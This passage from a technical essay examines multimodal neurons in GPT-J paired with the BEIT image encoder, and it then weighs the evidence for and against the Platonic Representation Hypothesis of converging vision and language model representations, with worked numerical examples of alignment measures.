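The language model was GPT-J, which has about 6 billion parameters. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Its 28 layers update these vectors, and a final step uses them to predict the next token. BEIT, a vision transformer trained without captions, encoded the pictures. Like a masked autoencoder, BEIT learned by filling in hidden patches, but it predicted a code for each patch instead of the patch's pixels.

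1. BEIT divides the picture into 196 patches and computes 1,024 numbers for each.
2. A linear projection turns each patch's 1,024 numbers into 4,096, so that they can take the place of a token's vector.
3. GPT-J receives the 196 projected vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text.

The projection came from an earlier study, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, by Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022). They trained it to produce captions for images in Conceptual Captions while keeping BEIT and GPT-J frozen. It has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% as many as GPT-J, and can only compute weighted sums of BEIT's outputs.

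### Scoring a neuron and decoding its output

Each layer of GPT-J has an MLP with 16,384 neurons, which makes about 459,000 in all. For a token's vector h, the MLP computes

m = W_out GELU(W_in h)

and the layer adds m to the token's vector. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU and also acts on each neuron separately, so there is reason to expect GPT-J's neuron axes to be meaningful. Each neuron has a fixed output vector in W_out, and its activation determines how much of that vector the layer adds.

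To find the neurons that mattered for a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues took the first noun that GPT-J produced, such as "horse". Let y be the noun's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, and let Z be a neuron's value before GELU at one image patch. The neuron's score is

g = Z × ∂y/∂Z.

The derivative is the rate at which the logit rises as Z increases. Multiplying it by Z estimates how far the logit would fall if the neuron were switched off. If Z is 2 and the rate is 0.3, the score is 0.6. The estimate is exact only if the rate is constant. Suppose instead that the logit rises at a rate of 1 until Z reaches 1, and at 0.3 after that. Switching off the neuron would then lower the logit by 1.3, more than twice the estimate. The team described the score as a rough heuristic. One backward pass through the network scores every neuron, whereas switching them off one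 at a time would take about 459,000 runs per picture.

The next step is to decode the neuron's output into words. GPT-J's output layer has a vector for every token in its vocabulary, and the dot product of the neuron's output vector with each of these shows which tokens the neuron promotes. Suppose vectors had two coordinates and the neuron's output vector was (2, 1). If the vectors for "horse", "river" and "teapot" were (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the dot products would be 3, 1 and −2, so the neuron would make "horse" more likely and "teapot" less likely.

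In GPT-J, neuron 2019 in layer 14 responds to horses in pictures and promotes the words "horses", "racing", "ponies" and "ridden". Another neuron, featured on Schwettmann and colleagues' project page, responds to water and promotes "swimming" and "fishes". These words come entirely from GPT-J's training on text, since nobody changed its weights afterwards.

The decoding assumes that a vector added in an early layer means the same as it would at the end of the network. Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of 28, where this assumption is least reliable. They also act at the image patches, so later attention heads have to carry their effect to the position where GPT-J predicts the caption.

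A high-scoring neuron may not represent anything in the picture. One neuron in layer 9 was among the 20 top scorers for five of seven randomly chosen pictures, and it decodes to strings such as "lihood" and "Advertisements". The team therefore kept only neurons for which at least seven of the top ten tokens were English words of three or more letters, which removed half of the high scorers.

To check whether the words fitted the pictures, the team used CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how similar a text and an image are. On 1,000 pictures, the neurons' words averaged 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the team shuffled the neurons among the pictures. GPT-J's own captions averaged 23.62. The comparison with captions favors the neurons, because the team used the highest score among each picture's neurons but had only one caption per picture. The comparison with shuffled neurons is more informative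 and shows a real but modest match.

### Where the translation into words happens

Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to language happens inside GPT-J, not in the projection. If the projection did the translating, it would turn a patch that shows a horse into something close to GPT-J's vector for "horse". To test this, they found the five tokens whose input vectors were nearest to each projected patch. For one patch of a snowboarding photograph, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Over 1,000 pictures, the nearest tokens had an average CLIPScore of 19.17, compared with 19.22 for random vectors and 27.89 for nouns from human captions.

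Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, give a reason to doubt part of this conclusion. A token's input vector is the same in every sentence, but its vector after several layers also reflects the words before it, so the researchers compared image patches with words in context. They ran about three million short picture descriptions through each language model, stored the vectors for every word at eight layers, and found the stored vectors nearest to each patch. GPT-5 then judged whether any of the five nearest words fitted the picture.

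This method made 68% of patches interpretable, averaged over 15 vision-language models and all the layers studied. The figure was only 32% when patches were compared with input vectors, as Schwettmann and colleagues had done, and 24% when they were decoded with the model's last step. When the patches first entered a language model, they most resembled the model's middle-layer representations of words, such as those in layers 8 to 16. The projection may therefore put image features into a form that text reaches only after several layers. If this also happens in GPT-J, the 2023 test failed to detect the patches' meaning because it compared them with the wrong vectors, and GPT-J does less of the translation than the team thought.

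However, Krojer and colleagues did not test GPT-J with BEIT. They tested nine other combinations of encoder and language model, and the projection was usually a small MLP trained on captions that averaged 167 words. They report that linear projections also gave interpretable patches. The judge was fairly lenient, though, because it counted a patch as interpretable if one word out of five was suitable, even if that word described something elsewhere in the picture or only a related idea.

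Three of the nine combinations used DINOv2. Most of their patches were also interpretable, but their captions averaged 4.4 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.8 for the combinations that used CLIP or SigLIP. DINOv2, the image-only model, failed all of Gjølbye and colleagues' tests of written words. An encoder can evidently supply features that lead a language model to the word "tiger" even if the encoder doesn't connect the written word to the animal.

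### How selective the neurons are, and what they do

Schwettmann and colleagues tested selectivity much as Network Dissection does, by comparing the regions where a neuron was most active with hand-drawn outlines of objects. For all 12 categories they tried, the multimodal neurons matched the outlines better than random neurons from the same layers. In eight example pictures, the overlap (IoU) for single neurons varied widely, from 0.06 to 0.68.

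A neuron that matches the outline of a horse could still respond to most other objects, so the team also tested selectivity across ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they took the 20 interpretable neurons that most often scored highly on its training pictures. On new pictures, each group was most active for its own class. But the classes were chosen to be diverse, so this doesn't show that a horse neuron responds more to horses than to zebras. The team also didn't report testing the neurons on drawings or on pictures of words. The results therefore support the lowest grade of abstraction for images, which is responding to one category across different photographs.

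To test for a causal effect, the researchers switched off the top-scoring neurons for each picture and measured the probability of the original noun. Switching off 6,400 neurons (1.4% of the total) reduced that probability by 80% on average. Switching off the same number of random neurons from the same layers hardly changed it.

The captions changed too, often to something related. "A dog with a cat" became "a lion and a zebra" after 100 neurons were turned off, and "a man and his horse" became "the soldiers on the road". Turning off 6,400 random neurons changed neither caption.

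This confirms that the score finds neurons that affect the caption. It is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because the team removed them in large groups and chose them by their estimated effect on that noun. GPT-J still produced the caption "A man and his horse" after the team removed its top 50 neurons. The model seems to spread a concept such as "horse" over many neurons, even if some of these respond to horses on their own.

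### How much the image encoder's training matters

Merullo and colleagues connected several encoders, including BEIT, to GPT-J through the same kind of projection. They chose encoders trained with different amounts of language. The table gives their results for captions and for questions about pictures, which GPT-J answered after receiving four examples. CIDEr-D measures how well a caption's wording matches human captions, giving extra weight to informative words and phrases.

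| Image encoder | Training | CIDEr-D | CLIPScore | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 variant | None | 4.8 | 49.5 | 37.4% |
| BEIT | Images only | 22.3 | 63.6 | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 variant | ImageNet labels | 36.2 | 68.9 | 39.2% |
| CLIP | Captions | 54.9 | 76.2 | 40.3% |

BEIT's captions were far better than an untrained encoder's, so the projection relies on what BEIT learned from images. But they were far worse than CLIP's. Schwettmann and colleagues wrote that the two were "on par", but neither the CIDEr-D scores nor the CLIPScores support that claim.

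With BEIT as the encoder, GPT-J's mistakes were often close to the truth. It described a giraffe as a peacock and a tennis racket as a baseball bat. Merullo and colleagues measured how near the nouns in each caption were to the correct ones in WordNet's hierarchy of meanings. By this measure, BEIT did about as well as the other two trained encoders, or better, for four of five groups of nouns. All three were equally good at conveying properties such as whether an animal is large or small. But GPT-J named the animal correctly for 13% of pictures with BEIT, 43% with the label-trained encoder and 59% with CLIP, according to the revised version of *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*.

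Besides supervision, the encoders differed in design, training pictures and the number of vectors they gave GPT-J per picture, which ranged from 2 to 196. The revised version included a better comparison between two forms of BEIT, one trained on images alone and the other then fine-tuned on class labels. Fine-tuning raised the CIDEr-D score from 22.3 to 51.0, close to CLIP's 54.9. Labels therefore closed most of the gap without captions or even the names of the classes. An encoder may be easy to connect to a language model mostly because it has learned to separate the categories that people have names for.

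This also helps to settle whether the BEIT in the neuron study had learned from labels, since Microsoft distributes a version that was fine-tuned on the labels of ImageNet-22k after its self-supervised training. Merullo and colleagues report using a version trained only on that dataset's pictures, without the labels. Its much lower score makes it very unlikely that they used the fine-tuned version by mistake. Schwettmann and colleagues followed the same procedure and also described their BEIT as having no linguistic supervision, so the neurons they studied almost certainly responded to features learned without captions or labels. As with DINOv3, language still influenced the choice of training pictures.

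### What the language model can supply by itself

Without any picture, GPT-J answered 37.0% of the questions correctly, more than it did with BEIT. Many of the questions have likely answers that it could guess. Captions raise a similar problem. Merullo and colleagues point out that a model that recognizes a beach might then mention a sandcastle simply because the two often occur together in text. This is a good reason to score neurons on the first noun of a caption, as Schwettmann and colleagues did, because earlier words in the caption influence it less.

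*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) studies where this visual knowledge comes from by varying the size of language models and the amount and kinds of text they are trained on. It recommends balancing text that is rich in reasoning with text that describes how things look. It also uses "blind" training on visual tasks to show how models can solve such tasks through language alone. A language model that already predicts visual facts well needs less information from the image encoder, so success with an encoder trained only on images can overstate what that encoder has learned.

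### Finding and editing the neurons in later models

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, looked for such neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, two models built to answer questions about pictures. Both use image encoders trained with captions, so the results do not bear on image-only features. They are still useful for judging the method. Pan and colleagues scored a neuron without gradients:

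s = o (w · v)

Here o is the neuron's activation just before the model produces a noun, w is the neuron's output vector, and v is the vocabulary vector for the noun. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a dot product of 3 scores 2 × 3 = 6.

The top neurons for "church" in LLaVA promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche", as well as "religious" and "Catholic". Most of the neurons Pan and colleagues found were in the higher layers, whereas those in GPT-J were mostly in the first third of the network. (*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes GPT-J's as lying in the "deeper layers", but they are deep only relative to the input.) The difference is probably due in part to the choice of score, since Pan and colleagues' score measures only a neuron's direct contribution to the output, while the gradient used for GPT-J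 also includes effects that pass through later layers.

The neurons Pan and colleagues found also matched the nouns in captions better than neurons found with the gradient score. In LLaVA, they scored 0.79 on a measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.65 for the gradient-score neurons. In InstructBLIP, the scores were 0.73 and 0.34. But the test is partly circular, because s is high only if the neuron's output vector promotes the noun.

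The neurons picked by the new score were also more consistent from picture to picture than those picked by the gradient method. In LLaVA, more than 20% of the top 100 neurons were the same across five pictures containing the same noun, compared with mostly under 10% for the gradient method. Here too the new score has a built-in advantage, because its dot product doesn't depend on the picture.

The score uses the moment just before the noun, so it could pick out neurons that help produce the word "church" whether the idea came from a picture or a sentence. The team's heatmaps partly address this concern, since the same neurons in LLaVA were most active at the image patches that showed the thing being named.

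The editing experiments are the most direct evidence that the neurons affect the model's output. Pan and colleagues adjusted the output vectors of the neurons for "bird" so that they would promote "cat" instead, using a single photograph of a bird on a beach. When the edited LLaVA then received a photograph of a different bird in a puddle, it described a cat sitting in a puddle. Its caption for a river with no bird stayed the same. The neurons therefore have the same effect in more than one picture. However, the edit seems to change the word rather than what the model recognizes, because after a similar edit, InstructBLIP described a sleeping cat as "a white food sleeping in a tree".

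### Two meanings of "multimodal neuron"

| | In CLIP | In GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Image encoder | Language model |
| Training of that network | Captioned pictures | Text only |
| What activates the neuron | A thing and its written name, both shown as pictures | Features of image patches, after a projection |
| Link to language | It responds to the written name | Its output promotes related words |
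| What captions trained | The whole image encoder | Only the projection |

CLIP's Spider-Man neuron is multimodal because both pictures and words rendered as images activate it, whereas GPT-J's horse neuron is multimodal because a picture activates it and its output promotes words. Schwettmann and colleagues did not report whether the word "horse" in a sentence also activates the horse neuron. Checking this would be the closest equivalent of the test that Goh and colleagues ran with rendered words.

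GPT-J's horse neuron does not show that BEIT has one. The projection combines all 1,024 of BEIT's outputs for a patch, so BEIT could encode horses along a direction without having a horse neuron. It might not even have a single direction for horses, because GPT-J's earlier layers process the patches before they reach the horse neuron in layer 14.

Schwettmann and colleagues state on their project page that "joint visual and language supervision is not required" for multimodal neurons to emerge. This is true of the two networks that the projection connects. GPT-J learned from text which words belong together, and BEIT learned from pictures which patches look alike. But the projection learned to connect them from millions of captions. Without captions or some other way to match pictures to words, nothing would make GPT-J respond to a picture of a horse with "horses" rather than "teapots".

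The experiment shows that image features learned without captions can activate neurons whose meaning comes from text, and that a linear map is enough to connect the two networks. A picture of a horse, for example, can activate an existing language neuron. Inverse grounding requires an image encoder to adapt to a text encoder, but BEIT did not have to change. So far, though, the links shown are between photographs and common nouns. Conceptual Captions leaves out people's names, so a projection trained on it would have had little chance to connect a man in a red and blue costume to Peter Parker.

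## Does the convergence of vision and language models make captions unnecessary?

Merullo and colleagues needed only a linear map to connect an image-only encoder to GPT-J, possibly because large vision and language models represent the world in similar ways even when they learn separately. If so, an image model might eventually learn from pictures alone whatever captions would have taught it. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging in this way, regardless of their objectives or whether they learn from pictures or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only by their shadows. Pictures and sentences are like those shadows, and the models would converge on a statistical description of the world that produces both.

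Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect vision and language models to converge. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They suggested that paired data such as captions might mainly reduce the number of examples models need. This resembles the weaker claim that captions help but are not necessary.

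### The argument from co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also described an idealized world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a series of events. Each event has exactly one picture and one sentence, and either of them is enough to identify the event. A model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best solution makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal to

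f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + c.

Here f(a) is the model's vector for a, P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. Suppose spiders and webs each have a probability of 0.1 and occur close together with a probability of 0.05. The ratio is 0.05 / 0.01 = 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. If spiders and teapots also each have a probability of 0.1 but occur close together with a probability of only 0.005, the ratio is 0.5 and the logarithm is about −0.7.

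In this world the probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities without captions. Huh and colleagues found something like this for colours when they counted which colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs. The resulting arrangement of colours resembled those in language models and human perception.

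The argument is less convincing for names and cultural associations. Text about comics often mentions Peter Parker and spiders together, but a photograph of an actor who plays him need not contain a spider. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof requires pictures and text to carry the same information. They give as a counterexample the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture. They suggest that the amount of information pictures and text share limits how closely two models can align in such cases.

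*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) raises further objections. A table of co-occurrences covers billions of items, and nobody has shown that vectors with a few thousand coordinates can reproduce it even approximately. CLIP learns its temperature, which changes the best solution. It is also unclear why the result should apply to language models, which don't learn by telling real pairs from random ones.

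### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured convergence with mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment. For n captioned pictures, let V(i) be the k pictures closest to picture i in the vision model, and let L(i) be the k captions closest to caption i in the language model. The alignment is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

m = (1/n) Σᵢ |V(i) ∩ L(i)| / k

The vertical bars stand for the number of items in a set. The formula compares only lists of items, so the two models can have different numbers of neurons.

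Suppose that there are five items, that k is 2, and that each model places the items along a line.

| Item | Position in vision model | Position in language model | Nearest two in vision model | Nearest two in language model | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crab | 0 | 3 | spider, web | river, spider | 0.5 |
| Spider | 1 | 1 | crab, web | web, crab | 1 |
| Web | 3 | 0 | bridge, spider | spider, crab | 0.5 |
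| Bridge | 4 | 6 | web, river | river, crab | 0.5 |
| River | 6 | 4 | bridge, web | crab, bridge | 0.5 |

The alignment is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.6. The web is closest to the bridge in the vision model, perhaps because both are made of lines, but closest to the spider in the language model.

The score depends heavily on k. With k = 1, no item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the alignment is 0. With k = 4, every list contains all the other items, so the alignment is 1 whatever the models have learned. Two unrelated models would score k / (n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 for k = 2. A score of 0.6 on five items is therefore weak evidence that two models have anything in common.

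### The evidence from 1,024 captioned pictures

For the main comparison, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and set k to 10, which gives a chance level of about 0.01. The vision models were transformers trained on ImageNet labels, on images alone (masked autoencoders and DINOv2), or on captions (CLIP). The language models received only the captions. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

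Language models that were better at predicting text aligned more closely with the vision models, and better vision models aligned more closely with the language models. But the highest alignment score was only about 0.16, which means the two models shared on average about 1.6 of an item's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference between the models.

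CLIP aligned more closely with language models than vision models trained without captions did, but its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet labels. These results suggest that captions move an image model towards the structure of language and that other training can move it away again. However, the models were also trained on different images. The comparison also doesn't refute the hypothesis, which is about what models converge towards as they grow. Captions would start to seem unnecessary if the gap between CLIP and image-only models closed with scale.

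Another result suggests that some of the misalignment comes from the test captions. The team used a language model to shorten detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and the longer versions produced higher alignment.

### Measuring the whole arrangement

Neighbour lists don't record how far apart distant items are. Two other measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA) and representational similarity analysis (RSA), compare the whole arrangement of items.

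For CKA, let K be the table of dot products between all pairs of vectors in one model, after subtracting the average vector from each. Let L be the same table for the other model. In its simplest form,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² ).

This is the cosine between the two tables, each treated as one long list of numbers. RSA instead lists the distance between every pair of items in each model, ranks each list from smallest to largest, and correlates the two sets of ranks.

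The two measures can give very different results. Suppose that two models place four items along a line as follows.

| Item | Vision model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 0 | 2 |
| Owl | 1 | 0 |
| Van | 10 | 12 |
| Taxi | 12 | 11 |

The CKA is 0.92, because both models place the birds far from the vehicles and these large differences dominate the sums. The RSA is only 0.43, because it counts every rank equally and the models order the distances differently. For example, the sparrow and the taxi are the farthest apart in the vision model, while the owl and the van are the farthest apart in the language model.

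### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that large models can also look similar because of their width and depth, regardless of what they have learned. Wider models produce vectors with more coordinates. If vectors have many coordinates and there are few test items, even two sets of independent random vectors have a CKA well above zero, and this chance level rises with the number of coordinates. Depth matters because Huh and colleagues kept the best score over all pairs of layers. Two networks with 12 and 24 layers have 288 pairs, and two with 24 and 80 layers have 1,920, so deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck.

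Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items of one model, so that pictures no longer match their captions, and calculating the score again. If the original score was a maximum over layers, they take the maximum for each shuffled version too. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that random pairings rarely exceed, and they rescale the original score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

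Scores below the threshold become 0. Suppose a small model has a CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large model has a CKA of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.17, so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

This correction removed most of the apparent convergence between real models on global measures such as CKA. Agreement about which items are neighbours remained significant, but agreement about the distances to those neighbours did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which items are close to each other.

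### What happens with millions of pictures

Even the agreement about neighbours may be less detailed than it seems. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections, called galleries. The alignment between DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA was as follows.

| Gallery | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
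| 1,024 items | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million items | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In the largest gallery, fewer than 1% of the ten nearest neighbours matched. This is still far above chance, but very low for models that supposedly share a representation.

Koepke and colleagues attribute the drop to the closer neighbours available in a larger gallery. In a small gallery, the nearest picture to a car may be another vehicle because nothing closer is available, and the nearest caption may describe that same vehicle. In a large gallery, DINOv2's nearest picture can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's nearest caption is about the same make of car. Both neighbours are reasonable, but they come from different image-caption pairs.

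To check whether large galleries lower every score, the team compared models of the same modality. At k = 1, alignment between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed at 0.59–0.62 as the gallery grew to a million items, and alignment between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed at 0.35–0.45. High scores are unsurprising for these pairs because the models had similar designs and training. DINOv2 and CLIP aligned less closely, but their score was still much more stable than those between vision and language models. Alignment within a modality fell by at most half, while alignment between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell about fiftyfold.

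The alignment between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1% of the gallery as the gallery grew. In a gallery of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours per item, enough to cover a broad category. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so Huh and colleagues' evidence concerns broad groupings, even though comparing only ten neighbours sounds detailed.

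CLIP learned from captions, but its alignment with OpenLLaMA also fell as the gallery grew to a million items, so image-only training can't be the only cause of the drop. The test did not include the text encoder that CLIP learned to match. Poor test captions don't explain the drop either. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the scores, but they still fell as the gallery grew.

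Koepke and colleagues also tested whether newer language models continue the trend Huh and colleagues reported. They compared 55 language models with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 items. Alignment levelled off among the newer models when language models were measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but it kept rising somewhat when they were measured by text prediction or common-sense questions. The comparison varied mainly the language models, so it can't show what would happen if vision models improved too.

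### Shared categories and different details

Koepke and colleagues tested what the models do share, using ImageNet photographs with long generated descriptions. They used the similarity between different vision models as a ceiling. DINOv2's alignment with language models reached 83–92% of this ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. As in the example with birds and vehicles, the models match on the largest differences but order many of the smaller ones differently.

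The team then rebuilt each model's vectors from a limited number of directions, starting with those along which the items vary most. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three directions and fell to 0.55 with all of them. Adding the other directions brought each model steadily closer to its own full arrangement of the items, so they were not just noise. Longer descriptions raised alignment only up to about 100–250 words, so details missing from captions explain only part of the gap.

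However, the models have more in common than how they divide photographs into categories. When the team compared photographs only with others of the same ImageNet class, RSA reached 77–85% of the ceiling. A vision model and a language model therefore seem to capture some of the same similarities among photographs within a class, such as one breed of dog, perhaps because the long descriptions mention pose and background.

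### Attempts to reconcile the results

Koepke and colleagues argue that Gröger and colleagues' two findings, the neighbour agreement that survived the correction and the global agreement that vanished, reflect the same coarse overlap, because ten neighbours out of about a thousand are not very local. They also argue that the short Wikipedia captions limited how much alignment Gröger and colleagues could detect. On the same 1,024 pictures, they found calibrated CKA scores of 0.66 with short generated captions and up to 0.82 with longer ones.

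In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They noted that neighbour lists are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, they used a global measure that ignores exact distances, based on minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items with the shortest possible total length of links.

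For the five items above, the vision model's tree links crab–spider, spider–web, bridge–river and web–bridge. The language model's tree links crab–spider, spider–web, bridge–river and crab–river. Three of the four links are the same, so the overlap is 0.75.

You and colleagues then made the measure stricter by giving each shared link the weight

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / t ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the link's lengths in the two models, after scaling, and t sets the tolerance. With t = 1, the link between the spider and the web gets a weight of 0.5, because it is twice as long in the vision model as in the language model. The crab–spider link also gets 0.5 and the bridge–river link gets 1, so the overlap falls from 0.75 to (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 4 = 0.5. With a very strict tolerance, only the bridge–river link would count, and the overlap would be 0.25.

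In real vision and language models, agreement about links generally increased with model size for both neighbours and trees, even after calibration. When the team also required similar distances, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, at both scales, but much less on how far apart the items are.

An October 2026 paper, *From Plato to Aristotle* by Shi, Han and colleagues, questions parts of all these accounts. About 88% of the tree links shared by the models they studied join an item to its nearest neighbour in at least one tree, so tree overlap mostly repeats the k = 1 measure. They show that calibrating a maximum over layers can create a false decline. In one family of language models, this calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they fixed the layers in advance, calibrated CKA still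 rose with size. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the drop in large galleries to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Overall, they explain that the studies test the same models with different strictness, and a pair of models can pass an easy test and fail a harder one. This resolves much of the apparent contradiction, but the fine-grained agreement is still missing, and the same change of scale had a far smaller effect on pairs of language models.

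### Shared attributes as an explanation

Bangachev and colleagues offer a reason why models might agree on neighbours but not on distances. They assume that each item has a small number of attributes and that every model encodes these along directions. A model's vector for item X is then

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + η.

Z is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. M contains a model's weight for each attribute, A contains the model's direction for each attribute, and η is noise. As before, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

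Suppose a spider and a crab share the attributes "animal" and "many legs", while a spider and a teapot share none. If the directions in A are nearly at right angles to each other and the noise is small, both models will place the spider closer to the crab than to the teapot. But one model might give more weight to "animal" and the other to "many legs", so the exact distances can differ.

To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of vectors from 24 models, including DINOv2, masked autoencoders, BEIT, CLIP and several language models. They used pictures and captions from COCO. Two models usually had more neighbours in common in their sparse features than in their original activations. The gain was largest between models of different types, and much of the masked autoencoders' unusually low alignment disappeared.

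The team also matched the features of each pair of models one to one and compared the total match with the total after shuffling the items. The real match was higher by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out unrelated features, but it doesn't show that most of them match closely, because with so many items even a weak relationship would stand out from chance.

If this explanation is right, separately trained vision and language models share many attributes without captions to connect them. But the proof that neighbours agree assumes that every model gives at least a minimum weight to every attribute an item has. That assumption is in dispute for an attribute such as "belongs to the world of Spider-Man", because an image-only model might give it no weight, while training on captions might lead a model to give it a large one.

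### Perfect alignment without a shared neuron

Even perfect alignment would not show that two models have the same neurons. Neighbour overlap, CKA and RSA all depend on similarities or distances between vectors, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Suppose model A has two neurons, and we create model B by rotating A's vectors by 45 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes ((x − y) / √2, (x + y) / √2). Each neuron in B then combines both neurons in A, although the two models are perfectly aligned by these measures.

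| Picture | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Bridge | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) |
| Igloo | (0, −1) | (0.71, −0.71) |

In model A, neuron 1 is positive only for the spider, so it is a spider neuron. In model B, neuron 1 has the same activation for the spider and the igloo, and neuron 2 has the same activation for the spider and the teapot, so model B has no spider neuron. Yet all the dot products are the same in both models. For example, the dot product of the spider and the teapot is 0, and that of the spider and the bridge is −1. CKA, RSA and neighbour alignment with k = 2 are all exactly 1.

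Conversely, two networks could each have a spider neuron among thousands of others but have low alignment because they arrange most pictures differently.

In practice, Huh et al. and Koepke et al. limited extreme activations before comparing vectors. This step treats each neuron separately, so rotating a model's activations could change its reported score slightly. But the step is meant to reduce the influence of outliers, and it doesn't test whether the neurons match.

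Training may not determine the axes either, because the next layer can undo a rotation if no step such as ReLU comes between them. For a simple linear network, Shi and colleagues prove that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the distances between representations the same in every training run, though individual neurons can still differ.

Some methods explicitly remove the axes from the comparison. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) finds the rotation that best fits a vision model's vectors to a language model's. With the best pair of models, the correct word was among the 100 nearest for about 64% of visual concepts, compared with less than 1% for the baselines. This is good evidence that the two models arrange concepts similarly. However, fitting the rotation requires matched pictures and words, and a good fit provides no information about the original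 neurons.

Huh and colleagues cite *Rosetta Neurons* as evidence that single neurons converge too. But the shared units in that study mostly respond to parts, colours and outlines, and the study did not include language models.

### From categories to named people

The agreement the studies found concerns broad categories more than individuals. In a gallery of 1,024 items, a photograph of Halle Berry and a caption about her could share several neighbours simply because both models group film stars together. Neither model would need to recognize her, let alone have a neuron for her. Koepke and colleagues' highest RSA score came from only three directions, far too few for each famous person to have a separate one.

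An average over many items can also hide failures on a few. With 1,024 items, each directly contributes at most 1/1,024 of the score, so an image-only model could place Spider-Man among unrelated things with little effect on its score.

In the main comparisons, the vision model received pictures and the language model received text. These comparisons did not test whether the vision model places an image of the word "spider" close to photographs of spiders. The tests in which DINOv3 grouped images of related words much as text encoders do are therefore more relevant to written names than the general alignment scores.

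*The Concept of Representation in ML*, a philosophical critique from July 2026, raises a more basic difficulty, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. A neuron that responds to both spiders and crabs might represent spiders and sometimes respond to crabs by mistake, or it might represent anything that is either a spider or a crab. Correlations between two models can't show which description is right, because both models might confuse the same things. The critique suggests also studying how models use their representations in tasks.

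### What convergence would have to show

A convergence study would need different test items to support the claim that captions are unnecessary for abstract concepts. It would need photographs, drawings and images of the written names of the same people and characters, along with close alternatives. For instance, an image-only model should place a photograph of Spider-Man closer to the written name "Peter Parker" than to the name of another superhero's alter ego. The set of candidates would also have to be large enough that a model could not score well just by grouping all superheroes together.

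The study would also need to train image-only and caption-trained models of several sizes on the same pictures. If the image-only models caught up on these items with size, captions would appear to save data or computation rather than provide something that pictures cannot. If the gap stayed constant for names but closed for ordinary objects, general convergence would be weak evidence that captions are unnecessary.

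Neither result would show which neurons the models have. To find out, researchers would have to match individual neurons and check whether a random rotation makes the match worse, as *Soft Matching Distance* does. If it does, that is evidence that the neurons themselves correspond, but if the match is unchanged, that is evidence of a shared arrangement.
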